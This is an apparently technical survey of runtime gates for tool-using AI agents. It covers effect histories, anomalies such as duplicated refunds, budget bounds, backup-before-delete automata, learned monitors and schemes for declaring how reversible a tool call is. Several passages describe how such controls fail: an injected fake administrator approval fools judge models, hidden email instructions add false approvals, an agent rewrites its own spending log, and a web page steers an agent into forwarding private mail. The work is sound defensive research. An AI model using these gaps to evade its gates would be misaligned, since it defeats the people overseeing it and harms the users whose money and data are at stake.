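*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses an *effect history* to describe eight problems, including duplicate effects. An effect history separates events in the world from the runtime's observations of them. The entry attempt(a, ℓ) means that the runtime made attempt *a* at operation ℓ, and externalize(a, e) means that the attempt produced effect *e*. The entry observe(a, s) gives the runtime's information about the attempt, where *s* is confirmed, failed or unknown.

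Other entries cover compensation, dependence between effects, and whether the whole workflow finished or aborted. An effect *survives* if it happened and nothing neutralized it. An execution is safe if the surviving effects are consistent with how the workflow ended.

Their main example is an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900 euro flight and a 700 euro hotel in parallel. A simplified history looks like this:

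```
attempt(a1, book_flight)   externalize(a1, flight)    900 euros
attempt(a2, book_hotel)    externalize(a2, hotel)     700 euros
abort(BookTrip)                                       1,600 exceeds 1,500
cmp(c1, a2)                neutralizes(c1, hotel)     hotel cancelled
survives(flight)                                      900 euros, non-refundable
```

Both bookings succeeded, but the traveller ended up with a flight and no trip. The runtime needed the prices and refund terms before booking anything, so a fuller report after each call would have come too late. A read-only quote from each service would have let it add 900 and 700 and stop. Provisional holds that expire automatically would also have worked.

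The full catalogue, with the capability needed to prevent each anomaly, is as follows:

| Anomaly | Example | Capability required |
|---|---|---|
| A1: duplicated effect | An invoice payment gets no reply, the runtime sends it again, and both go through | Recognition of repeated requests for the same operation |
| A2: missing effect | The runtime assumes that an unconfirmed payment succeeded and completes the order, but no payment happened | An authoritative outcome, and joint commitment where several effects must happen together |
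| A3: orphaned compensation | The runtime refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened | A way to settle the outcome before compensating |
| A4: uncompensated residue | The trip is off, but the non-refundable flight remains | A way to prevent or neutralize leftover effects |
| A5: premature effect | An offer letter goes out before the approval, which is then denied | A preview, or a hold before the effect becomes visible |
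| A6: contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the workflow later releases | Tracking of which effects depend on which, and control over when they commit |
| A7: conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates from the same starting version | Coordination of access to the shared resource |
| A8: phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see an effect, and when |

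A1, A2 and A3 all begin with an unknown outcome, after which the runtime sends the request again, assumes success or compensates. Trofimov and Novikov count A3 as a violation because the runtime issues the refund before it is known whether the original payment happened, and it remains a violation even if the payment turns out to have happened. A refund tool can avoid this by checking for the payment first and issuing the refund only if it finds one.

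Better reports of outcomes would help most with these three. The other five can occur even when the runtime knows the result of every call. Preventing them generally requires a mechanism other than reporting, such as a hold, a working cancellation or a mediator that puts conflicting requests in order.

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that every loss of control their model can represent belongs to one of three families: uncertainty about outcomes (A1 to A3), the structure of a workflow (A4 to A6) and interaction with others (A7 and A8). They deliberately leave out some failures, including a tool wrongly declared reversible, which is an important omission for any safety check that relies on declarations.

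### Four limits of black-box tool calls

A runtime makes a black-box call when it can send a request and read the reply but has no other control over the service. Trofimov and Novikov list four things that such calls cannot guarantee. They derive these limits from their definitions but leave formal proofs for later, so they have weaker support than Li's two propositions.

1. **A safe ending after an unknown outcome.** Suppose the tool offers no idempotent repeat, status lookup or durable acknowledgement. After a timeout, sending again risks A1, finishing risks A2, compensating risks A3, and aborting without compensation risks A4. Waiting avoids all of these but leaves the workflow unresolved. Some services return a handle with which the runtime can check progress, but the reply that contains the handle can also get lost. A key that the caller chooses in advance does not have this weakness.
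2. **Repair of irreversible conflicts.** If two irreversible effects clash and their order matters, the runtime has no general way to fix the result, because it would have to undo one of them and apply it again. Something has to put the calls in order beforehand.
3. **Reversal of other people's reactions.** Once a supplier has acted on an offer, withdrawing the offer does not withdraw the supplier's action. The runtime can only control when the offer becomes visible.
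4. **All-or-nothing release across several tools.** A runtime that buys two non-refundable tickets from different companies may crash between the purchases, and it may then be unable to complete the second or undo the first. To avoid this, both companies would have to support a protocol in which each prepares its part before either commits.

### Guesses, time limits and asking for help

An agent can still guess well. Suppose a business knows that 95% of its timed-out refunds never ran. If its agent retries every one, 1,000 timeouts will lead to about 50 double refunds, or $2,000 in excess payments at $40 each. Some businesses would accept that loss, but probably not the same 5% risk of duplicating a $400,000 payment to a supplier.

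*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that when a safety check guesses from fixed information in a single decision, each tolerated rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of wrongly blocked calls. No rule or combination of rules can do better with the same information. A second model reviewing the same timeout message therefore cannot get below this minimum, though more detailed information sometimes lowers it.

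Ray's result assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect the information it receives. But an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing something else, which gives a fallible gate more chances to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a test with a 5% chance of passing each unsafe proposal has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe a check that rejects an action if it would add a violation in any state compatible with the evidence, however unlikely that state is. Their method uses probabilities only to choose among the actions that pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true state remains under consideration as long as it was included at the start and the service behaves as declared. An undeclared type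 of failure could break both conditions.

Li's first proposition does not apply if the agent knows how late a request can take effect. If no request can take effect more than 90 seconds after its timeout, and lookups lag by two minutes, the agent can wait three and a half minutes, look, and then decide safely. Li notes that few services document such a limit. Where delays have no firm upper bound, any wait leaves some risk. In Li's simulated cases with widely varying delays, even an hour was long enough only 82% of the time. Zhu and colleagues mention that the business can also stop a late request by withdrawing the authorization in time, if the service checks authorization at the moment of commit.

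The proposition covers only agents that are certain to complete the task, so it also does not apply to an agent that stops and asks for help. Asking for help delays the task, and the person needs either better evidence than the agent has, such as the payment company's logs, or the authority to accept the risk. Zhu and colleagues count such a handoff as a separate outcome from completing the task. They recommend that it include the requests made so far, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished obligations, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. An effect record would contain much of this information.

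A spending limit can hold even while the outcome is unknown. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps uncertain effects charged against the budget. Suppose the billing agent may refund $200 a day and has $140 in confirmed refunds when Ms Okafor's $40 request times out. The gate then leaves the agent $20 to spend, so the limit holds even if the refund went through. If the request never ran, the agent has $40 less available than it should. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) applies a similar rule to reservations, which are not released because of a timeout or a missing receipt. The $40 would stay charged until the payment company confirmed that the request had ended without paying Ms Okafor.

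## Theory: safety bounds computed over recorded effects

A *safety bound* is a limit on cumulative or worst-case effect that a gate enforces, such as "refund no more than $500 in total". The gate evaluates one proposed call at a time, so it also needs the relevant history, in this case the refunds the agent has already made, in a form it can check quickly. An effect record can supply that.

### A running total in the state

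Let c(s, a) be the cost of action *a* in state *s*, such as the dollar amount of a refund, and let B be the limit. Costs are never negative, so a total that passes B stays above it. Keeping the whole history within B is therefore the same as keeping the total within B after every step, which a gate can do with one stored number, *z*:

```
start:     z = 0
allow a:   only if  z + c(s, a) ≤ B
update:    z′ = z + c(s, a)
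```

The total starts at or below B and no allowed action raises it above B, so it never exceeds B. Adding *z* to the state is called *state augmentation*. For this rule, the gate can ignore the rest of the history, because any two histories with the same total leave the same margin below B.

Suppose the business caps each refund at $250 and the billing agent's total at $500, and the agent proposes three refunds of $200:

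| Refund | Per-call check | Check on the total | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 ≤ 250, pass | 0 + 200 ≤ 500, pass | $200 |
| Second | 200 ≤ 250, pass | 200 + 200 ≤ 500, pass | $400 |
| Third | 200 ≤ 250, pass | 400 + 200 > 500, refuse | $400 |

Every refund passes the per-call check. Only the recorded total distinguishes the third refund from the first.

The technique comes from control theory and reinforcement learning. A *constrained Markov decision process*, the standard model in safe reinforcement learning, gives an agent a task cost to minimize and a separate safety cost whose expected total (its average over runs) must stay within a limit. A billing agent that is equally likely to refund nothing or $1,000 meets an average limit of $500, although half its runs exceed that limit by $500.

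Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted the limit to hold in every run. They added the remaining budget to the state and gave the agent a large penalty once the budget fell below zero. When they kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the state, an agent balancing a simulated double pendulum became too cautious and left part of its budget unused, apparently because it could not tell how much was left. The penalty discourages the agent from exceeding the budget, whereas a gate would refuse the call. With the penalty alone, the agent can still exceed the budget during training, and in one harder environment a few runs did so afterwards too.

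*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to tasks that have no end point. Ray extends it to tool-using agents with a gate that keeps a separate total for each recipient and day, and proves which rules such a gate can enforce without ever blocking a compliant sequence of calls. The gate can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at a definite point, so that it can refuse the call that would cause the violation. A spending limit meets this condition, but "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the confirmation could always still come later.

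### Counting a refund whose outcome is unknown

Now suppose the second refund times out. As in the earlier example of a daily limit, the gate keeps counting the uncertain amount against the budget. It tracks C, the total of confirmed refunds, and U, the most that the unresolved ones could have cost. It allows a call only if C + U + c(s, a) ≤ B.

| Event | C | U | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
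| First refund confirmed | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| Second refund times out | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| Agent proposes the third refund; gate refuses | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| Payment company reports that the second refund ended without effect | $200 | $0 | $300 |
| Agent proposes the third refund again; gate allows it | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| Third refund confirmed | $400 | $0 | $100 |

If the payment company had instead reported that the second refund went through, that refund's $200 would have moved from U to C, and the third refund would have stayed blocked. A reply of "not found" would not be enough to free the allowance.

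In the fifth row, the gate counts the third refund before anyone knows its result. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime design, similarly reserves the maximum possible usage before it dispatches a call. It releases the reservation if the call certainly never started, and counts the maximum as used if the outcome is ambiguous and no better measurement exists. Its budgets cover computing resources such as processor time, not money. The monitor in *Trident* (2026) updates its stored values only after a tool succeeds. That works for storing an account number that the tool returns, but a spending total kept this way would omit a refund whose reply was lost.

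Reserving early also prevents a race condition. If the gate updates the total only when calls finish, two calls that arrive together can both pass by counting the same unspent $300.

### One budget for many agents

Limiting each agent does not ensure that a group's combined exposure stays acceptable. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents at a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. With only per-order caps and per-agent rate limits, exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget kept exposure within the tolerance in every run.

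The runtime charges each order against the budget based on the loss likely to remain after recovery, not the order's face value. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. The runtime charges 52% of the value because the actual loss is below that level in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, so the budget allows 32 such orders, compared with 16 under a cap on face value. A draft order that the agent can cancel uses little of the budget, while a signed contract uses much more because it is harder to reverse.

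Before each order, the runtime checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company, and either reserves the charge in all three or refuses the order. All ordinary purchases before the alert went through, but only 14% of the burst did. Once the budget was used up, later purchases had to wait for the next period. Halting the agents in response to observed losses worked less well. When losses were observed 50 time steps late, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the orders had already committed.

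The bound can fail when the ledger charges too little for an action. When Mohammadi halved the charges, 32% of runs went over the limit. When colluding agents' final transfers were labeled "refundable", 77% did. In another test, the event that set off the buying also cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, and 59% of runs went over while the ledger still showed them within budget. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in real systems too, undercharging should lead to losses that the ledger does not show, whereas people notice overcharging because it blocks useful work.

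### An ordering rule as a small automaton

Some rules concern the order of events instead of an amount. Take "no deletion without a confirmed backup since the last write". A gate could search the history for the last write and then look for a later backup. An automaton with two states gives the same answer from a single stored word for each file:

| Current state | After a write | After a confirmed backup | Proposed deletion |
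|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Protected | Refuse |
| Protected | Exposed | Protected | Allow |

Every file starts as exposed. The sequence "write, backup, write" leaves a file exposed, so the gate blocks its deletion until another backup succeeds. The effect record should include each file's current state along with the running total.

The worst case for an unknown outcome depends on the event. A backup that timed out may have failed, so the file should still count as exposed. A write that timed out may have taken effect, or may yet do so after the next backup, so the file should count as exposed until the write's outcome is known. A backup confirmation should also name the version of the file it covers, since a backup that started before a write can finish after it.

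Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, provide a rule language whose SINCE operator fits this case, because a rule can require that no write has happened since a confirmed backup. The operator can look only at events that concern the same resource, so backing up one file does not unlock the deletion of another. They prove that their checking program agrees with the formal meaning of the rules for every possible history. In customer-service tasks with five small open models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that changed something in violation of the rules, and guarded agents made none. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with a guard that explained its refusals.

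A gate can also keep the full history of calls and their results, as in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025). Before each new call, a logic solver tests whether the history plus that call satisfies the rules. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Rules can refer to any detail in the history, whereas an automaton stores only what its rule needs.

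Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a language model write a new policy for each task, and their software compiles the policy into an automaton. Sometimes a call fits the policy in more than one place, such as when the user has asked for two jobs that each begin with an inbox search and the first search could belong to either. The software keeps every state that fits the calls so far and drops the ones that later calls rule out. On a benchmark of 97 short tasks, agents completed between one and five fewer tasks than they did without a policy. The policy comes from the user's request, and Tiffany and colleagues point out that the request alone isn't enough to determine whether an action is irreversible enough to need confirmation, which would require a separate check.

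### Monitors that learn from past runs

The gates above block a call at the moment it would break a rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) is meant to intervene earlier by estimating how likely a violation is. In its household example, the rule forbids leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. The monitor reduces each situation to three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The software then counts how often one combination of facts leads to another across 30 recorded runs of each task. In the example, "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

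The resulting table of probabilities is a *Markov chain*. The monitor uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and Wei combine the chain with a small automaton, so that the state again stores a piece of history, in this case a countdown. The automaton stays idle until, say, the light turns yellow, then counts down 100 steps. If the car stops in time, the automaton returns to idle. Otherwise it enters a permanent violation state.

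They tested household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. With a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The driving tests used a simulator without a language model. A threshold of 0.3 provided up to 15.84 seconds of warning with no false alarms, but a threshold of 0.5 produced false alarms on 75% of safe runs, and 0.7 on all of them.

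Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and Wei calculate that the driving model would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and that the strongest guarantee for household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the facts in the current state. If those facts leave out whether a backup exists, more runs will not correct the estimate for a deletion.

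*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from experts' rules and revises them using records of agents' runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The software finds the runs that the current rules misclassify, then looks for the smallest set of yes-or-no properties that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. It tries edits based on those properties and keeps the best. For example, a rule that blocks destructive commands might gain an exception for temporary files.

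The evaluation used 291 runs and measured the rules by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs caught. For agents running code, F1 rose from 0.698 to 0.980 and false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For household robots, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.933, but that score seems to cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data, including ones the software learned from. A separate test on unseen tasks is probably a better guide, with an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots.

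AutoSpec's rules apply to one event at a time, so they cannot track a total or an order by themselves. Ma and colleagues leave operators for time and order to future work, but a property can already refer to history. If the software could read the property "backed up since the last write" from the effect record, AutoSpec could use it to refine a rule about deletion.

### Keeping a way back

A bound can also require that the agent can always reach an acceptable state. Call a state *recoverable* if some sequence of available actions is certain to lead from it to an acceptable one. The gate allows a step only if every state the step might produce is recoverable. When there are few states, a runtime can find the recoverable ones by working backwards. It starts with the acceptable states, adds every state from which one action is certain to lead into the set, and repeats until it finds no more.

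The earlier proposal was to delete Ms Okafor's records while her refund is pending. In an acceptable state, she has her money, and if the refund fails, the business needs her contact details to get it to her. The gate allows the deletion if the business can restore those details from a backup. Otherwise, the business may have no way to reach her, so the gate blocks the deletion until the refund completes. The gate doesn't need a rule about contact details, because the refusal follows from the pending refund in the effect record.

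This test is looser than requiring an undo, because compensation is enough. It also partly enforces the rule about confirming payments, since a gate can refuse any step that would make a confirmation impossible, though it cannot make the agent send one. *MENTOR* (2026) plans ahead in a related way, by building a graph of how a task may unfold and marking which calls are unsafe and which make progress at each point. When it blocks a call, it returns advice on which call to make first or how to correct the arguments.

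Recovery paths can depend on the same money. A business that keeps $300 in reserve for repeat payments can recover if one of two pending $200 refunds fails, but not if both do. The record therefore has to reserve the cost of each recovery path, as it would for spending. Recovery paths can also expire. If Ms Okafor's backup lasts until 30 June and her refund is still pending on 1 July, the state has become unrecoverable even though the agent did nothing. Refusing calls cannot prevent this, so the runtime also needs to act before a path expires.

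### Small errors over many actions

A running total involves only arithmetic, but other checks depend on judgement, such as whether an email contains private information. Suppose an agent takes 200 irreversible actions, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and passing the gate anyway. The chance of at least one such error is:

```
however the errors are related:   at most  200 × 0.001  =  20%
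if the errors are independent:    1 − 0.999^200         ≈  18%
```

Keeping the first figure at 1% would require an error rate of 0.005% per action, or one in 20,000. The error rate depends on both the agent and the gate. If a gate misses 5% of wrong actions, the error rate is 0.1% when 2% of the agent's proposed actions are wrong, and 0.5% when 10% are.

If the errors share a cause, the chance of at least one is lower, but errors are more likely to happen together. At the extreme, there is a 0.1% chance that all 200 actions are wrong, and otherwise none are. The average number of errors is 0.2 in every case, but 200 wrong deletions at once could be much harder to recover from than an occasional single one.

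Language-model judges seem far from such error rates. Ray calibrated 23 of them on short instructions, some harmless and some malicious. When the tolerated miss rate was 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything. In another test, a short note claiming an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. It therefore seems wise to check recorded amounts and states wherever a rule allows it, and use a judge only for the rest.

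### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee of a spending limit is a chain of two inequalities:

```
true total  ≤  recorded total  ≤  B
```

The gate's arithmetic secures the second inequality. The first depends on how the runtime keeps the record.

Every effect has to pass through the gate. If a colleague issues a refund from the payment company's dashboard, or the agent issues one through a command line, the recorded total will be too low. A write that bypasses the gate also makes the backup rule unreliable, because it leaves an exposed file marked as protected. Sankar and colleagues partly address this by blocking tools whose effects they cannot model, such as general shell commands.

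The recorded charges must not be too low either. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, and a tool that refunds more than it reports would break that assumption. Mohammadi's design never lets the agent set a charge, and if it cannot identify an effect, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit. Even so, the charges are reliable only if people write and audit the tools' specifications correctly.

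Finally, the model must not be able to edit the record. If the total exists only in the conversation, a summary of that conversation can omit a refund, and an instruction hidden in an email can add a false approval. The runtime of Sankar and colleagues takes its facts from the live database and its own log, so text in a tool's output claiming that the customer has agreed does not count as consent. The same protection has to cover the agent's tools, because an agent that can write to the log file can reset its own spending limit.

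## Theory into specification: declaring what a call will do

A gate decides before a call runs, so someone has to declare in advance what the tool can change. Developers can write these declarations in several vocabularies, which range in detail from a set of four yes-or-no hints to a five-level scale with rules and fallbacks. The vocabularies classify even ordinary calls, such as sending an email, differently.

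### The Model Context Protocol's four hints

In the Model Context Protocol, a *server* is a program that offers tools, and a *client* is the software on the agent's side that calls them. The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, lets a server attach four optional hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
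| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates, not just additions | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

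The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only.

A client should assume that a tool without hints modifies its environment, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These defaults are the worst case, so any hint that differs from its default makes the tool look safer. Although an accurate hint saves the user an unnecessary prompt, a wrong one removes a needed check. Under the specification, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server, because that server could label a tool read-only and use it to delete files.

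During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) described the resulting compromise in a March blog post. Every property is only a hint, and how much weight a client gives it depends on what is known about the server. A company can build policy on hints from servers it runs, but hints from a server someone found on the internet are informational at best. The post also says that hints are not contracts, so if safety depends on a statement being true, something such as network controls or a sandbox should enforce it.

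Even when the four hints are accurate, they don't cover whether anyone can undo the call, what undoing it would require or how long that stays possible. The destructive hint comes closest, but it only separates destructive changes from additive ones, so sending an email counts as additive even if it can't be unsent. Developers can declare more in a general metadata field, but an off-the-shelf client won't act on a key it doesn't recognize.

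### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi designed their Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, to declare recovery directly. There are five:

| Class | Name | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes no outside state, within a declared boundary | Act autonomously |
| R1 | Restorable | A record of the earlier state exists, the acting party can write it back, and nobody outside its control has observed the change | Go ahead and report it afterwards |
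| R2 | Compensable | A known follow-up can bring about an acceptable substitute for the old state, at a cost with a predictable limit | Get approval first, or spend from a budget agreed in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Getting back takes a person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of work; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Get approval every time |
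| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it beyond recovery, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act autonomously |

An agent may still carry out an R4 action if a person explicitly authorizes it. The classes describe calls that succeed as requested, so they don't cover a tool that malfunctions.

A change can meet the R1 criterion at first and fail it later. Suppose the billing agent changes the postal address on Ms Okafor's account. The change starts as R1 because a log contains the old address and the agent has permission to edit the account. It stops being R1 once a printing company has received the new address for this month's invoices.

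A tool's base class reflects the broadest effect it can have, and a call with several effects takes the class of the most severe one. Rules can assign a lower class to narrower uses of the tool, based on the call's arguments. The classifier tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the call keeps the base class.

A rule should lower a call's class only when the call matches a specific safe form, not just because it contains no obviously dangerous words. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes. The classifier treats any call it does not recognize as R4.

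A business can also lower the class of a call by saving the earlier state first. Under this *capture rule*, it has to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The runtime must then confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If it can't, the call goes back to its underlying class. For a tool that edits private files, the rules might work out like this:

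```
edit_file(path, changes)
  preview only, nothing written              R0
  copy of this file saved and confirmed      R1
  anything else                              R4
```

This has much the same effect as making a backup a precondition of deletion in planning. The lower class is available only in states where the action can be undone.

The log entry for each such decision must identify the copy it relied on. A copy of one file can't lower the class of a payment, a disclosure or an edit to a different file. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete, so an R1 label is only as reliable as the backup software that made the copy.

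### EffectWorld's types, flags and footprints

Kovalenko and Redchych built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop, to train and test small models. Every tool in it has one of four effect types, and each type comes with a rule of conduct:

| Type | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Do not call it for a value already known |
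| READ | Reads state without changing it | List emails | Do not repeat it unless a write has happened since |
| WRITE | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | Read the state first |
| DESTRUCTIVE | Removes data, reaches people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email, issue a refund | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Each tool also has an idempotence flag, which is independent of its type, and a footprint that names the resources it reads and writes. In this scheme, a declaration for the billing agent's refund tool might be:

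```
refund_charge(charge_id, amount)
  effect:      DESTRUCTIVE
  idempotent:  no
  reads:       charge:{charge_id}
  writes:      charge:{charge_id}
```

When the agent requests a refund on charge 7731, the footprint becomes `charge:7731`. Software can then check the agent's calls against three conditions without using a model to judge them. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not have repeated a write that isn't idempotent, and it must have read each resource before changing it. Kovalenko and Redchych call a run that meets all three *effect-safe*.

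Such a declaration takes little work to write, but it is easy to leave an effect out. The one above omits two effects of Ms Okafor's refund: the reduction in the company's Stripe balance and the notice that Stripe emails to her. A checker that relied on it would treat refunding her and emailing her as unrelated.

### The cost of a change of mind

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it costs to adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task:

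- An *Idempotent* action leaves the world unchanged, so there is nothing to undo.
- A *Reversible* action has an exact inverse, which is usually cheap.
- A *Compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further action can reach a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. If the old action conflicts with those instructions, this cost is unavoidable.
- An *Irreversible* action has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. If it conflicts with the new instructions, the agent cannot fully satisfy them.

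The Idempotent class therefore corresponds to the protocol's read-only hint, not its idempotent hint. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but deletion does not belong in this class.

They also define a *reversibility ratio* for a whole task:

```
ρ(T) = (number of Idempotent or Reversible tools) / (number of tools available for task T)
```

Suppose an agent has five tools, which read records, edit private files with a saved copy, issue refunds, send email, and delete records without a backup. Only the first two count toward ρ, so ρ is 2/5, or 0.4. If the business added a recycle bin from which the agent could restore deleted records exactly, the deletion tool would count too, and ρ would rise to 0.6. Using a better model would not change ρ, because the ratio depends only on the tools.

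Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of *n* actions should contain at least (1 − ρ)·n whose reversal has an unavoidable cost, which is 6 in every 10 for the first set of tools. This seems to require the extra assumption that the agent uses its tools about equally often. The ratio is the same for an agent that reads 50 records and sends one email as for an agent that reads one record and sends 50 emails. It is useful for comparing sets of tools, but a gate should count calls to measure how much an agent has already done that can't be recovered.

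### Five calls under four schemes

The table applies each scheme to the same five calls. Some labels, such as EffectWorld's for a refund, come from the papers' examples. Others, including all the protocol hints and the Reversibility Class for a refund, follow from the definitions.

| Call | Protocol hints | Reversibility Class | EffectWorld | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Read-only | R0 | READ | Idempotent |
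| Edit a private file | Destructive, closed-world | R1 with a confirmed copy, otherwise R4 | WRITE | Reversible, if the old contents survive |
| Refund a charge | Destructive by default, not idempotent, open-world | R2 if reversing it has a known, bounded cost; otherwise R3 or R4 | DESTRUCTIVE | Irreversible once settled; before that, possibly Compensable |
| Email a customer | Not destructive, not idempotent, open-world | R4 | DESTRUCTIVE | Compensable |
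| Delete a record without a backup | Destructive, idempotent, closed-world | R4 | DESTRUCTIVE | Irreversible |

The schemes agree about reading and largely agree about deletion. Their labels for the other three calls differ for different reasons.

They disagree about whether to presume that the file edit can be undone. EffectWorld's WRITE type treats the change as something that can be corrected later and doesn't require a saved copy. The agent must read the file before changing it, so the old contents may still be in the conversation, but nothing guarantees that they are complete or that the runtime will keep them. Waghmare and Sufi assume the contents are lost until the runtime confirms a copy. Their approach looks better suited to a gate, because an overwritten file without a copy is no easier to recover than a deleted one.

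The protocol's hints cannot separate the file edit from the deletion at all. Both tools modify their environment, both can destroy existing data and neither reaches outside. If the edit replaces the whole file, both are idempotent too. Waghmare and Sufi have a fallback that converts trusted hints into classes:

```
read-only                          R0
otherwise, open-world              R4
otherwise, not destructive         R1
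otherwise                          R3
```

The fallback gives R3 to both the edit and the deletion, although the edit is R1 with a confirmed copy and the deletion is R4. They differ in whether a backup exists, which no hint covers. The fallback also never produces R2, because the hints cannot express compensation.

EffectWorld puts any action that moves money, including a refund, in its most severe type. Zhai and colleagues give a settled financial transaction as an example of an irreversible action, but they count a booked ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi want evidence about the specific way an action would be reversed, and they warn that having a refund or delete operation does not show that all the consequences are bounded. The business can recover Ms Okafor's $40 only if she pays a new charge. That depends on another person, so R3 seems the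 best fit. An agent could issue R2 refunds from a pre-approved budget but would have to ask before issuing each R3 refund.

### Why deleting a sent email does not undo it

Suppose the billing agent emails Ms Okafor another customer's invoice, and the business later deletes the message from her mailbox. A check that compared the mailbox's contents before the email and after the deletion would find no difference and report a successful undo.

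But Ms Okafor may already have read, copied or forwarded the invoice, and deleting the message does not undo that. Waghmare and Sufi classify the consequences of an action as well as the object it leaves behind. They rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A business can override many of their classes if it documents a reason, but it cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

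The same reasoning applies to harmless content that leads someone to act, as in the phantom compensation Trofimov and Novikov describe. A supplier may already have turned down other work by the time the sender withdraws an offer.

Zhai and colleagues call the same email compensable because they are asking whether the agent can still satisfy a user who has changed the instructions, and a correction is often enough for that. Waghmare and Sufi are asking whether the agent may send the email without approval. A declaration can serve both purposes if it has separate entries for exact undo ("none") and follow-up ("send a correction"). The gate can then require approval before the email goes out, and the agent will have a follow-up to use if the email turns out to be wrong.

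The R4 rule, however, covers only intended delivery. If a change of state triggers a notification, Waghmare and Sufi classify the call by how recoverable the change is. An agent's email to Ms Okafor about her refund is therefore R4, but if Stripe emails her the same words because the agent issued the refund, that email does not raise the refund's class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may assign a higher class, and that the boundary between intended and automatic messages needs clearer guidance. Until that guidance exists, a declaration should list automatic messages separately so that a gate can take them into account.

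### What a label leaves out

One objection to fixed labels is that the same tool can need different labels in different situations. Closing a browser tab may or may not lose a draft, depending on the website and the browser. "Outside" in the open-world hint could mean outside the machine or outside the company's network, depending on where the server runs. Rules about arguments and the capture rule handle some of this variation, but a rule can only use facts that the runtime supplies. If nobody has recorded that a backup exists, a rule can't use the backup to lower the class of a deletion.

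Risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of a tool that searches email. It becomes dangerous when the same agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send data out, because a malicious page could instruct the agent to find private messages and forward them. The developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". A fixed declaration on the search tool can't show whether the other two capabilities are present.

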